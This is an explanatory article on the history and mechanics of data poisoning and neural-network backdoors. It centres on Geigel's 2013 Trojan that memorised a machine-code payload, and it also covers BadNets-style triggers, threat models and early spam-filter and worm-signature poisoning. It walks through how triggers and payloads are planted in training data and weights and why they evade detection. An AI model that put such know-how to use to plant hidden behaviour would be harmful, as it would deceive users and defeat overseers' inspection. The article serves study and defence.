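# The first backdoor attack on a neural network (2013) and the origins of data poisoning research

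## What poisoning, backdoor and Trojan attacks are

Data poisoning is an attack that changes a machine-learning model's behaviour by tampering with its training data. The attacker only needs to get false or doctored examples into that data, and doesn't have to break into the finished system. Poisoning can give a model a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, an input or pattern chosen by the attacker. A backdoor in a neural network is also called a neural Trojan. Research on poisoning began around 2006 with attacks on spam filters and network-security software. In 2013 Arturo Geigel published a "neural network Trojan" that output a hidden malicious program when it received one chosen input, and in 2017 researchers demonstrated backdoors in deep image classifiers.

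### How a model learns from data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort emails into "spam" and "legitimate", or identify which of the ten numerals a handwritten digit is. To train one, developers collect training data, a large set of examples each paired with a label giving its correct class. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers mostly agree with the labels. In a neural network, most of those numbers are weights, which determine how strongly each unit responds to the units before it.

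The units stand in layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, one of the papers behind the later interest in backdoors, write the output of layer *i* as

*a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers from the previous layer (for the first layer, the pixels of the image), *w*ᵢ holds the weights, *b*ᵢ holds constants called biases, and φ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The last layer gives a probability for each class, and the network outputs the most probable class.

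Training means finding weights that make the total loss small. The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer for an example moves away from the label. The usual method runs an example forward through the layers, computes the loss, and then uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first, to find how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. It shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to further examples, usually passing through the whole dataset many times. It never checks whether a label is true. An image of a 3 with the label "7" changes the weights by the same process as a correct example, and often changes them more, because the network's answer for it starts out further from the label.

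A deep network is a neural network with several hidden layers between input and output. It may have millions of weights, and Gu and colleagues note that training one often takes weeks on many processors. Classical machine learning covers the other methods, such as naive Bayes, support vector machines, and anomaly detectors based on means or principal components. A naive Bayes spam filter, for example, counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail and combines the counts into a score. Its designers choose words as the features in advance, whereas a deep network learns its own features from raw pixels. The amount of computation needed for training also matters to an attacker. A spam filter needs little, so its owner can retrain it often on incoming mail, which gives outsiders a way to reach the training data. Training a deep network takes so much more that its owner may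 have someone else do all of it.

### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

Poisoning attacks differ in which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, illustrates this with a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants errors in general. The tampered training examples shift the boundary between the two classes, so the model starts to classify ordinary stop signs as speed limits. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misread one or a few particular stop signs, without altering those signs. The model still classifies nearly all other signs as before. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a sticker, to some of the training images and gives those images a chosen label,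 in this case "speed limit". The model learns to connect the sticker with the label and then classifies any stop sign bearing the sticker as a speed limit.

Authors use these terms differently. Security specialists often call indiscriminate poisoning an availability attack, because it makes the system useless to its legitimate users, and class the other two as integrity attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, follows this usage. The term "targeted" is more confusing. Gu and colleagues apply it to any backdoor for which the attacker fixes the exact wrong answer in advance, regardless of whether the test input is altered.

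All poisoning takes place at training time. Evasion attacks instead alter the input to a finished model. The altered input is called an adversarial example, such as an image changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model misclassify it. Backdoor attacks also use an altered input to get a wrong answer, but Vassilev and colleagues remark that they are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. An evasion attacker has to find a weakness the model already has, so the alteration depends on the model, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness and can choose an inconspicuous trigger. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, add that a backdoor trigger should work on any input and in any model trained on the poisoned data, while an evasion attack typically perturbs one specific input.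 This is a difference of degree, because some evasion attacks cover many inputs at once. Gu and colleagues argue that preventing adversarial examples would not eliminate backdoors, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of inputs and treat inputs with those properties differently.

### A worked example with invented numbers

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a developer has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, about 6,000 of each digit, drawn in white on a black background. An attacker takes 600 of the images (1%), none of them 7s, paints a small white square in the bottom right corner of each, and changes the label to "7". The developer doesn't know about the change and trains a network on all 60,000 images.

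The developer measures the network's clean accuracy, the share of untampered test inputs it gets right, on 10,000 new images. The network reads 9,890 correctly, or 98.9%. A network trained on unpoisoned data would have read 9,900 correctly, and the difference is too small to alarm anyone.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Measuring it leaves out the 1,000 of the 10,000 test images that show a 7, because a network without a backdoor should read those as 7 too. Someone who knows the trigger then adds the white square to the remaining 9,000 images. The network reads 8,950 of them as 7, a success rate of 99.4%. As a control, the tester can show the same 9,000 images to the network without the backdoor, which reads perhaps 20 of them as 7.

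The two figures can both be high because they describe the network's behaviour on different inputs, and the network can learn to do well on both. Of the images of a 3, roughly 67 now carry the square and the label "7", while more than 5,900 keep the label "3". The shape of the digit is therefore still strong evidence for "3", and ignoring it would greatly increase the loss. The square appears on all 600 falsely labelled images, and it looks the same every time, which no handwritten stroke does. According to Goldblum and colleagues, models learn backdoors because the content of the poisoned images contradicts their labels, so the model comes to rely on the trigger, which is easy to learn.

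The equation for a layer makes the point more exactly. In the clean images the corner is black, so its pixels have the value 0. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel gets multiplied by 0 and contributes nothing to the output. In a network where each first-layer weight serves a single pixel, backpropagation also leaves that weight alone on clean images, since the size of its correction is proportional to the pixel's value. Only the 600 poisoned images move the weights that read the corner. Suppose that training ends with a clean 3 scoring 12 for "3" and 2 for "7", and with the square adding 20 to the score for "7". A 3 with the square then scores 22 for "7" against 12, and the attacker wins. Without the square the addition is zero and the answer stays "3". (In the convolutional networks common in image work, weights serve many positions at once, so the separation is less tidy.)

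A simple linear classifier could learn the same rule from the same data, but a deep network has much more capacity. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point to its ability to memorise poisoned examples without doing noticeably worse on benign ones. Triggers much subtler than a white square need that capacity. The trigger must also be rare in ordinary use. If ordinary images often had a white corner, clean accuracy would drop and the developer would look for the cause.

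Indiscriminate poisoning is meant only to lower clean accuracy, so the drop in accuracy measures its effect. For targeted poisoning, the success rate is the share of chosen targets that the model misclassifies. To get a meaningful figure, experimenters normally have to repeat the attack on many targets, retraining the model each time.

### What the attacker controls

An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Poisoning research has considered attackers with very different levels of power.

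The weakest attacker only supplies some of the data, while the victim collects examples from outside, chooses the algorithm and does the training. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish a passive route, where the attacker leaves corrupted data on the web for automated collectors to find, from an active one, where the attacker sends samples straight to a system that learns from them, such as a spam filter or a chatbot. This attacker often cannot set the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware classification, where anyone may submit a file but its label comes from antivirus signatures or other outside methods. Such an attacker needs a clean-label attack, in which every tampered example still carries a label that a human would call correct, unlike the 3 with a white square and the label "7".

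Even in this setting, some indiscriminate attacks on deep networks assume control of almost the entire training set, and Cinà and colleagues note that success under such conditions is not very surprising. Goldblum and colleagues complain that training-only attacks, which never alter the test input, tend to assume the attacker knows the victim's whole dataset.

An attacker who trains the whole model for the victim has far more freedom. In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, a user sends a trainer the training data and the network's architecture (the number and size of its layers) and gets back weights. The user tests the network on a private validation set and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a threshold *a*\*. A malicious trainer must therefore return weights that pass a test on data the trainer has never seen, but that give a different answer from an honestly trained network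 whenever the trigger is present. The trainer can alter the data, the algorithm's settings or anything else in the training process, but cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, because the user has fixed the architecture, so the weights must encode the detection. A user who downloads a ready-made model and adapts it to a new task runs a related risk.

Ordinary indiscriminate poisoning is pointless for such a trainer because, as Cinà and colleagues note, a model with visibly reduced accuracy would fail the user's validation. They mention one exception, "sponge" poisoning, which slows the model's predictions without affecting its accuracy.

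The most powerful attacker also controls the program around the model, meaning the code that loads it, feeds it inputs and acts on its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues list a related capability, control of the source code of the learning algorithm or of the third-party libraries it uses, and cite an attack that tampers with the randomness in training to damage performance on chosen classes. Controlling the surrounding program gives the attacker a wider choice of payload, which is the action to be carried out once the trigger appears. In the digit example, the payload is a wrong label, which the network can output by itself. If the payload is a program to be run, as in Geigel's Trojan, the network can at most output the numbers that encode it, and other software has to turn them into a file or a process and execute it.

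### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the attacker now changes 600 labels in the digit data to "7" without painting any squares. This is label flipping, a form of data poisoning named for what the attacker changes rather than for the attack's aim. Random flips amount to weak indiscriminate poisoning; Vassilev and colleagues say that degrading a model generally this way may require flipping a large percentage of the labels. If the attacker instead relabels images that closely resemble one particular 3, the aim is targeted poisoning. Flipped labels can also produce a backdoor, even though no training image contains the trigger. Zhao and colleagues do this with a method called FLIP, which chooses the false labels so that training on unaltered images follows nearly the same path as training on images with the trigger would. Cinà and colleagues define backdoor poisoning as requiring a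 visible trigger in the training set, which excludes this attack.

"Backdoor" is best kept for what a model does, and "data poisoning" for one way of making it do so, because an attacker can create a backdoor without tampering with any data. Suppose a malicious trainer trains a digit reader on clean data, then edits its weights by hand so that a white corner adds 20 to the score for "7". Gu and colleagues allow their attacker to set weights directly in this way. The user ends up with the same behaviour as before, so this is a backdoor, but no data has been poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues would call it model poisoning, their term for attacks that work through control of the model itself. Goldblum and colleagues describe an intermediate case, an attack by Liu and others in which the attacker obtains a finished model, generates artificial data from it, adds a trigger to that data and retrains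 a few layers. The attacker poisons the artificial data, while the original training set stays clean.

A model file that carries ordinary malicious code is harder to classify. Some model file formats let a program inside the file run as soon as somebody opens it. Such a program may steal passwords while the network still reads digits correctly. It needs no trigger in the network's input and does not depend on training, so it is neither poisoning nor a backdoor in the sense above, though a security engineer might well call it a Trojan. In the standards literature, Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks that resemble traditional cyberattacks to other taxonomies, but they also count malicious code that a supplier adds to a model as a form of model poisoning.

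One way to tell a backdoor from conventional malware is to replace the model's weights with honestly trained ones and leave the rest of the file unchanged. If the harm persists, it came from conventional malware stored with the model. If it stops, it depended at least partly on the weights. Geigel's Trojan counts as a backdoor by this test because the network had to learn its response to the chosen input, although the Trojan's payload was the kind of program that conventional malware delivers.

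## The 2013 neural network Trojan and its claim to be first

Geigel (2013) presented the attack as a proof of concept in *Neural Network Trojan*, a 42-page paper in the *Journal of Computer Security*. He worked in the electrical engineering department of the Polytechnic University of Puerto Rico. The paper's abstract outlines the method, and his doctoral dissertation, *Unsupervised Learning Trojan* (Geigel, 2014), sets out the assumptions and mathematics behind it and names the test data.

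The word "Trojan" came from conventional malware. Geigel quotes Whalley's 1999 definition of a Trojan as a program that the user believes will do one thing but that also does something else, which the user would not approve of. The 2013 attack fits this definition literally. The user receives a program containing a neural network that does its advertised job, but on one particular input the program runs code the user never agreed to.

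### How the payload gets into the weights

The attacker in this threat model has almost complete control. The attacker writes or alters the program, trains and tests the network, sets the training parameters and decides how to represent the data as numbers. The user only runs the finished product. The malicious trainer in Gu and colleagues' later threat model has less power, because the user fixes the architecture and receives only the weights.

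The attack begins with a payload, a short piece of machine code. Because machine code is a string of bits, a neural network can learn to output it. The attacker converts the payload into training examples with the same format as the ordinary ones, then trains the network on both sets mixed together. The trained weights encode both the intended task and the payload, though no single weight contains a readable piece of code.

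The attacker also changes the program that uses the network's outputs. This program normally treats the outputs as answers, but when the chosen input arrives, it interprets them as code. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes this step as decoding the output sequence into the attacking code and storing it in the device's memory, from which the computer can run it.

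The training has to achieve two things that normally conflict. For the intended task, the network must generalise, which means giving sensible answers to inputs it has never seen. For the payload, it must memorise, because approximately correct machine code is useless. Geigel calls this the embedding problem: can a network trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data memorise the payload, *P*′, and still generalise over the benign data, *B*′? He writes the mixture as

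Ω = φ₁(*X* | *C*ₚ′) + φ₂(*X* | *C*ʙ′)

where each term describes how the inputs *X* are distributed within one of the two categories. The formula leaves out how much of the training set each category makes up. With weights, as statisticians usually write a mixture, it becomes

*p*(*x*) = π *p*(*x* | *P*′) + (1 − π) *p*(*x* | *B*′)

where π is the payload's share of the examples. The 2013 attacker can give π any value, because the attacker builds the training set. With too small a share the network may fail to memorise the payload, and with too large a share it may do the intended task badly.

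### A toy version that prints "HI"

Suppose a program uses a neural network to control sixteen garden sprinklers. The network takes ten yes-or-no readings as inputs (is the soil dry, is it raining, and so on) and has one output for each sprinkler, with 1 for on and 0 for off. An attacker wants the program to print "HI". In ASCII, H is 01001000 and I is 01001001, so the word takes sixteen bits, one for each output. The attacker picks one of the 1,024 possible combinations of readings that should never occur in a real garden, such as one that reports heavy rain under a cloudless sky. The attacker then adds 50 copies of it, each labeled with the sixteen bits of "HI", to 1,000 genuine training examples.

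After training, the network waters the garden sensibly on ordinary readings. On the chosen combination, its outputs round to the bits of the string, starting with 0.02, 0.97 and 0.03, which become 0, 1 and 0. An unaltered program would turn on sprinklers 2, 5, 10, 13 and 16. The altered program detects the combination, splits the bits into two groups of eight, looks up the letters and prints "HI". In Geigel's attack, the bits stood for machine code, and the program ran them. Jin and colleagues describe that attack as using a sequence of inputs and outputs, which would let a small network deliver a payload longer than its output layer.

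If the last output for H rounds to 1 instead of 0, the toy prints "II". In machine code, a wrong bit can crash the program. If a network gets each bit right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it gets both letters right with probability 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. For a 100-byte payload, which has 800 bits, the probability is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. To deliver that payload correctly nine times in ten, the network could make no more than about one error in 7,600 bits. An image classifier with a backdoor needs less precision, since the score for the attacker's class only has to exceed the other scores.

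Geigel looked for a minimal payload with as few recurring strings as possible, so that the network could memorise it and keep most of its ability to generalise. Repetition probably matters because an ordinary feedforward network always gives the same output for the same input. Such a network can't spell HIHO using each letter as the cue for the next, because H would have to produce I the first time and O the second.

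He also assumed that the program could correct the network's outputs to make up for incomplete training. In the toy example, the altered program could flip a bit that the attacker knows will come out wrong. This makes the attack easier but reduces the network's part in it, since a program that corrected every bit would itself contain the whole payload.

### Two versions, their tests and detection

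Geigel built two versions for different circumstances. One was a basic backpropagation network. The other, the Neural Network Trojan with Sequence Processing Connections (NNTSPC), had a gating function after the network that was activated by one of the inputs. In the sprinkler program, such a gate could use an eleventh input as a switch, sending the outputs to the sprinklers when the input is 0 and to the decoder when it is 1.

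He tested the attack with a synthetic payload and with an existing binary one. The dissertation names two data sets, a synthetic one and the Congressional Voting Records, a public collection that pairs the votes of members of the US House of Representatives with their party. A network for the voting data predicts from a member's votes whether the member is a Democrat or a Republican. Neither the abstract nor the dissertation's account of the paper gives the clean accuracy, the number of successful runs or the size of the networks. Both sources support the claim that the attack worked as a proof of concept, but they don't show how reliably it worked or how much it reduced accuracy.

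Geigel emphasises that the Trojan is polymorphic, meaning that its appearance can change from copy to copy while its function stays the same. Malware writers often achieve this by encrypting part of the code. With a neural Trojan, different training parameters produce different weights that carry the same payload. A scanner that searches files for a known string of bytes would find nothing in the weights. Geigel concludes that the Trojan is extremely difficult to detect while encoded, and that a defender may be able to recognise it only after the program has decoded and executed it.

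This argument is convincing for the weights but less so for the program as a whole. Every copy also needs a decoder and a way to switch it on, and these are ordinary code. An inspector who found a program that turned a network's outputs into executable instructions would have good reason to be suspicious, whatever the weights looked like. Geigel acknowledges this in the dissertation, saying that an attacker has to keep the added code small to avoid detection.

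### The dissertation of 2014

In the dissertation, Geigel asked whether a similar Trojan could work in unsupervised learning, where an algorithm looks for structure in unlabeled data, for example by sorting it into clusters. The attacker no longer builds the training set and so cannot choose π. Instead, the attacker intercepts a sample of the user's data, estimates how the algorithm will group the rest, and injects points that encode the payload. The program can find these points again only if they end up in a cluster of their own.

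The dissertation's abstract states that the attacker "does not control most of the environment". This is true of the data, but the attacker still has access to the source code, and in every version an altered program identifies and decodes the malicious cluster. The dissertation therefore relaxes only one of the two strong assumptions made in 2013.

Geigel attacked three algorithms, using four public data sets of 527 to about two million records and payloads of 51 to 428 bytes. The first algorithm, k-means, assigns each data point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the centres settle. In an example using 10,000 records from the Statlog (Shuttle) data, the payload alone hardly moved the centres. Geigel added further points in batches of 50 and reached the separation he wanted at 400. He warned that so many extra points,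 so far from the real data, could make a user suspicious.

A Kohonen network has a grid of units that it adjusts until neighbouring units respond to similar inputs. The payload has to share this grid with the user's data. In one series of tests, a 113-byte payload had 2 errors on a grid of 50 by 50 units, 7 on 40 by 40, 57 on 30 by 30 and 94 on 20 by 20. The user, not the attacker, normally chooses the grid size.

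Adaptive resonance, the third algorithm, opens a new cluster whenever an input differs too much from the existing ones, and a setting called vigilance determines the threshold. The attack usually succeeded with this algorithm but was sensitive to that setting. In one test, the algorithm separated the payload perfectly at a vigilance of 0.13 and made errors at 0.14.

Geigel then used a Friedman test, which compares rankings across repeated trials, on four attacks (two were for the Kohonen network). He concluded that none did significantly better than the others, but this doesn't follow from his own figures. The rank sums he gives for six trials are 18.5, 10, 9 and 22.5, which his formula converts to a test statistic of 12.95, not the 11.125 he reports. The correct value exceeds his threshold of 12.838, so the choice of attack did make a significant difference, and adaptive resonance had the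 best ranks. He described the overall success as moderate and attributed this partly to choosing many of the parameters at random, whereas a real attacker would look for the best ones.

### What Geigel claimed, and earlier candidates

The claims to priority come from Geigel's own dissertation, where he states that his 2013 Trojan was the first of its type, meaning attacks with a Trojan payload encoded in the data, and that his paper was the first to propose attacking machine-learning algorithms through Trojans. He doesn't mention deep networks in either statement, so calling his work the "first published backdoor attack on a deep neural network" goes beyond what he claimed and needs separate evidence.

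The paper appeared in 2013, in volume 21, issue 2 of the journal, four years before the better-known work on image classifiers. It is harder to establish whether anybody had done the same thing earlier, but the dissertation's literature review covers some closely related work.

Some of these are poisoning attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors, which researchers had been publishing since 2006. In one of them, the attacker sends messages that combine text from trustworthy sources, such as news articles, with words typical of spam, so that the filter learns to accept certain later messages. This comes close to creating a hidden weakness, because the attacker prepares the filter in advance for an input they have chosen. But the filter is not a neural network, and the attack makes it more lenient towards spam without teaching it a separate trigger.

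Other papers in the review used neural networks for encryption. In 2002, Kanter and others trained two networks together until they synchronised, and used the result as a cryptographic system. In 2012, Ismail and others encrypted messages with a multilayer perceptron, a standard feedforward network. Both groups used trained networks to conceal information before Geigel did, but in their systems the sender and receiver cooperate, and no victim is misled about what the network is doing.

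None of these works combines tampered training data, a neural network and a trigger. This supports Geigel's claim to be first but cannot prove it, because he may have missed an older paper that combines all three. It is therefore safer to call his Trojan "the earliest known" than "the first".

### Whether altered code rules out a backdoor

The argument against calling the 2013 attack a backdoor is that it requires an altered program. A wrong label can cause harm in an unaltered program, but in the sprinkler example an unaltered program turns on five sprinklers and prints nothing. An attacker who can alter the program could also put the malicious code there directly, so on this view the network is only a container for conventional malware.

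There are good replies to this objection. If someone moves the tampered weights into an unmodified program, the chosen input still produces the attacker's bits, which a network trained without tampering would not output. In the toy example, the network misbehaves slightly in response to a trigger when it turns on the wrong sprinklers. Every backdoor also needs a program to act on the network's outputs. A misread stop sign, for instance, does no damage until the car's software acts on the reading.

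On balance, the basic version contains a backdoor, but its harmful payload also requires the program to be compromised. The case is weaker for the NNTSPC, where a gate outside the backpropagation network responds to one of the inputs. If the gate alone detects the trigger, the network supplies the payload but does not control its release.

Jin and colleagues make a related objection, calling the attack "not universal enough" because it needs a neural network that forms part of a program. Any network in use runs inside some program, so the objection makes most sense as a point about who supplies that program. A user who downloads only the weights and runs them in separate, uncompromised software would be safe from Geigel's payload, but not from a backdoor that makes the network output a wrong label. This limits where the attack can work, but Jin and colleagues don't deny that it was a Trojan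 attack on a neural network.

Geigel's trigger was a specific input, whereas Goldblum and colleagues expect a backdoor trigger to work when the attacker adds it to any input. Excluding Geigel for this reason would also exclude a hypothetical attack in *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017), in which a vendor trains a face-recognition network to accept a spy as someone with legitimate access. The trigger in that attack is the spy's face, with no added pattern.

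### Whether the network was deep

Geigel calls his simpler version a "basic backpropagation network". That phrase describes how the network learns but not how many layers it has, because backpropagation works with one hidden layer or many. Neither the abstract nor the account in the dissertation gives the number of layers.

The attack's success also does not imply that the network was deep. Jin and colleagues cite Cybenko for the theorem that a feedforward network with a linear output layer and at least one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a compact region, given enough units. Depth can make learning more efficient, but a shallow network can in principle memorise a payload. The toy sprinkler example has only 1,024 possible inputs, so one sufficiently large hidden layer could store the correct response to each, including the trigger.

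The case for calling the network "deep" is therefore based largely on association. Jin and colleagues include Geigel in a survey of attacks on deep networks, and his attack would presumably work on a deep network too, but neither point shows that the network he built was deep. His own descriptions of the work don't support the word "deep", though "neural network" is accurate.

### Whether he poisoned data

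Geigel's abstract describes a network "trained with a compromised dataset and modified code". The compromised dataset makes the attack data poisoning in the usual broad sense of the term.

Geigel's dissertation uses "poisoning" more narrowly, to mean inserting malicious points to mislead the algorithm that evaluates the data. He lists it as one of three kinds of vulnerability, along with using the training cycle to embed a payload and compromising the program or hardware on which the algorithm runs. In his view, an attack that uses all three can count as a Trojan horse. He also contrasts his unsupervised Trojan, which used the algorithm to bring a payload into a system, with earlier attacks on machine learning, which aimed to subvert the learning process.

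In the classic poisoning scenario, an honest trainer uses data that somebody else has corrupted, but in the 2013 attack the attacker trains the network and the victim may never see the training set. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) call this "full control" in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* and treat it as a standard setting for backdoor attacks. The 2013 attack thus used poisoned data in today's sense, but it did not show that an outsider could plant a backdoor by contributing data alone.

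### Why the surveys give different dates

Guo and colleagues write that the earliest works to demonstrate backdoors in deep networks appeared in 2017. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, by Cinà and colleagues, also dates backdoor attacks to that year. *A Survey on Neural Trojans* gives the same year and credits "Liu et al." with finding that a few malicious training samples could embed hidden functionality in a network. Two 2017 papers have a first author named Liu. The description fits *Neural Trojans* better than *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues, which starts from a model that has already been trained.

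Guo and colleagues' date applies to deep networks. If Geigel's network had a single hidden layer, their statement and the claim that he published the first known backdoor in a neural network are both correct. The two conflict only if his network was deep or if someone drops the word "deep" from the 2017 claim.

His payload would also be hard to fit into their framework, because it is a program and they assume a classifier that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An attack success rate for the 2013 Trojan would have to be based on something other than labels, such as the share of runs in which every bit of the payload comes out correctly. Guo and colleagues limit their survey to image and video classification to keep its length manageable, so they imply no judgement on the attacks they leave out.

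Geigel's attack might meet Cinà and colleagues' condition that the trigger be visible in the training set, since the network has to learn its response to the chosen input from examples. But they work with a pattern that an attacker can place on many different images, and the 2017 experiments are the natural starting point for research on such patterns.

Jin and colleagues come closest to giving Geigel a place in the same history. They describe his attack right after that of Gu and colleagues and introduce it with "Similarly", which could mislead readers because Geigel's attack came four years earlier. They also say that he added trigger patterns to the original benign data, which sounds much like Gu and colleagues' method, but in his own account the payload is a separate data set that he mixes with the benign one. They class the attack as a "data-driven" Trojan, which they define as one that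 treats the model as a black box and works only through the data set. The attack fits that class imperfectly because Geigel also modified the program. It has something in common with their "lib-based" Trojans, which hide in the software libraries that a network depends on.

The shared vocabulary adds to the confusion. In 2013, Geigel used "neural network Trojan" to mean a network that carried a program. *A Survey on Neural Trojans* uses "neural Trojan" for any hidden malicious function that a trigger pattern can activate. Someone looking for the earliest misclassification backdoor can therefore search for "neural Trojan" and find Geigel's paper.

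*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), which is about malicious changes to the chips that run networks, lists Geigel's paper in its references immediately before *Neural Trojans*. The citation is evidence that a later group knew of the paper, which matters for its influence but not for whether it came first. Whether or not Gu and colleagues or the other researchers of 2017 knew the paper, Geigel's attack is earlier than theirs, and their image backdoors are a different kind of attack.

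### Later attacks through code and weights

After 2017, several groups altered the network or its surroundings directly instead of the training data. In their survey, Guo and colleagues mention attacks that change the weights after training, but set them aside as less common. This exclusion follows from their definition, which ties a backdoor to the training set. Anyone who uses that definition to exclude Geigel's modified code must also exclude attacks that edit weights.

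*An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) proposes an attack on a deployed deep network that needs no retraining on poisoned data. The attacker connects additional neurons to the target model. Both this attack and Geigel's assume an attacker who can change more than the data, but Geigel needed poisoned examples because he wanted the same weights to hold the payload and perform the intended task.

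*TrojanNet* is closer to this idea of concealment. It hides an entire malicious network within a benign one, called the transport network, whereas Geigel's Trojan hid a conventional program. *TrojanNet* also offers a proof that detecting the hidden network is computationally infeasible. Geigel had argued plausibly, but not proved, that his Trojan would be hard to detect because its weights could vary so much from copy to copy.

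Jin and colleagues extend the list to Trojans in software libraries and hardware. Geigel's dissertation had already named the program and the hardware as places where an attacker could compromise a learning system. In these attacks, as in Geigel's, a defender who inspects only the training set or only the weights can miss the component that does the damage.

The closest relative of the gated version is recent. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) concerns a wheeled robot whose neural controller sets the angular velocities of the left and right wheels, ω_l and ω_r. The attacker trains a second, small network separately and runs it alongside the controller. This Trojan network outputs a multiplier *m*, and the robot receives

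(*m*ω_l, *m*ω_r)

When *m* is 1, the robot moves normally. Any other value changes the speed of both wheels, and even a small deviation from 1 can alter the robot's path considerably. The attack doesn't alter the controller's own weights.

Like the NNTSPC, the 2026 robot attack uses a gate that acts on the output of a network that does its intended job. Geigel's gate releases a payload that the main network has memorised, whereas the robot's main network has learned nothing malicious and a separate network supplies the harmful signal. The robot's motors then carry out the altered command, with no hidden program to decode. In this respect the 2026 attack resembles a misclassification backdoor more than Geigel's does, even though its main network contains less of the Trojan.

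## The first poisoning attacks, on spam filters and intrusion detectors, 2006 to 2010

Theorists began to study learning from tampered data about twenty years before security researchers developed poisoning attacks. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning from examples, and in 1985 he extended it to cover examples corrupted by an adversary. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li worked out how much corruption any learner can tolerate.

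### How much malicious data a learner can tolerate

In this model a learner requests examples one at a time. Each time, there is a fixed probability β that the adversary supplies the example, which can be anything at all. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The learner has to find, with high probability, a rule with an error rate below *e* on genuine data. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this for every distribution unless

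β < *e* / (1 + *e*)

The result applies to nearly any class of rules, however many examples the learner sees. For *e* = 0.1, the limit on the share of malicious examples is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%, so no learner can guarantee 90% accuracy if 10% of its examples are malicious.

The proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose a spam filter requests examples of spam and the adversary supplies one in eleven. In the first situation, genuine spam is 90% pill adverts and 10% lottery notices, watch offers are legitimate, and the adversary always supplies watch offers. Out of 1,100 examples labelled "spam", the filter receives on average 900 pill adverts, 100 lottery notices and 100 watch offers. In the second, watch offers make up the 10% of spam, lottery notices are legitimate, and the adversary supplies lottery notices, so the average counts are the same. The adversary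 disguises the difference between the legitimate examples in the same way, so they don't help either. The filter has to guess which situation it is in, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of genuine spam. An adversary with a larger share can produce the same effect by supplying honest examples some of the time.

Kearns and Li chose these distributions to make learning as hard as possible. Random mistakes do far less harm. Angluin and Laird had shown that some learners can cope with random label errors at any rate below one half. Even with malicious errors, a learner with enough examples can succeed if β is below *e*/4 and the true rule belongs to a known finite class. It can choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, although finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computation.

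The limit is still a standard reference. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) cites it to show that the noise rate is essentially the lowest error rate any learner can reach. But the limit did not show attackers how to attack a particular program. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), Kloft and Laskov complained that this line of theory had no connection to modern learning algorithms.

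### The taxonomy of 2006

In March 2006 Marco Barreno and four colleagues published *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which classifies attacks on learning systems by three properties. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues restated this classification for a spam filter in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*.

Influence describes what the attacker can reach. In a causative attack, the attacker affects the training data, whereas in an exploratory attack, the attacker only sends emails to a trained filter and observes its decisions. The security violation is either a loss of integrity, when spam gets through, or a loss of availability, when the filter blocks legitimate mail. Specificity distinguishes targeted attacks on one type of email from indiscriminate attacks on a broad class.

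The scheme has eight combinations, and the four causative ones are forms of poisoning. It allows for attacks that reduce availability for a single kind of message, and Nelson and colleagues went on to build one. Later usage excludes such attacks by equating availability attacks with indiscriminate poisoning.

Barreno and colleagues analysed only a hypothetical detector. Two other groups, working independently, attacked an existing design in the same year.

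### Worm signature generators, 2006

Both groups attacked Polygraph, a system that generates signatures for worms. A worm is a program that spreads itself between computers, and a signature is a pattern that lets a firewall recognise and block it. A polymorphic worm changes its code from copy to copy, but it has to keep a few bytes the same because the break-in depends on them. Polygraph searches for these fixed strings, or tokens, in a pool of suspicious network flows (a flow is the data sent over one connection) and checks them against a pool of innocuous flows.

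It can generate three types of signature. A conjunction signature blocks any flow that contains every token in a set, and a token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed order. A Bayes signature scores each token by how much more common it is in suspicious flows than in innocuous ones, and blocks flows whose total score exceeds a threshold.

In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues designed a worm that sends a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy can't infect anything, but it has the same source and destination as the real copy, so it also ends up in the pool of suspicious traffic. With one decoy per copy, half the pool is mislabelled.

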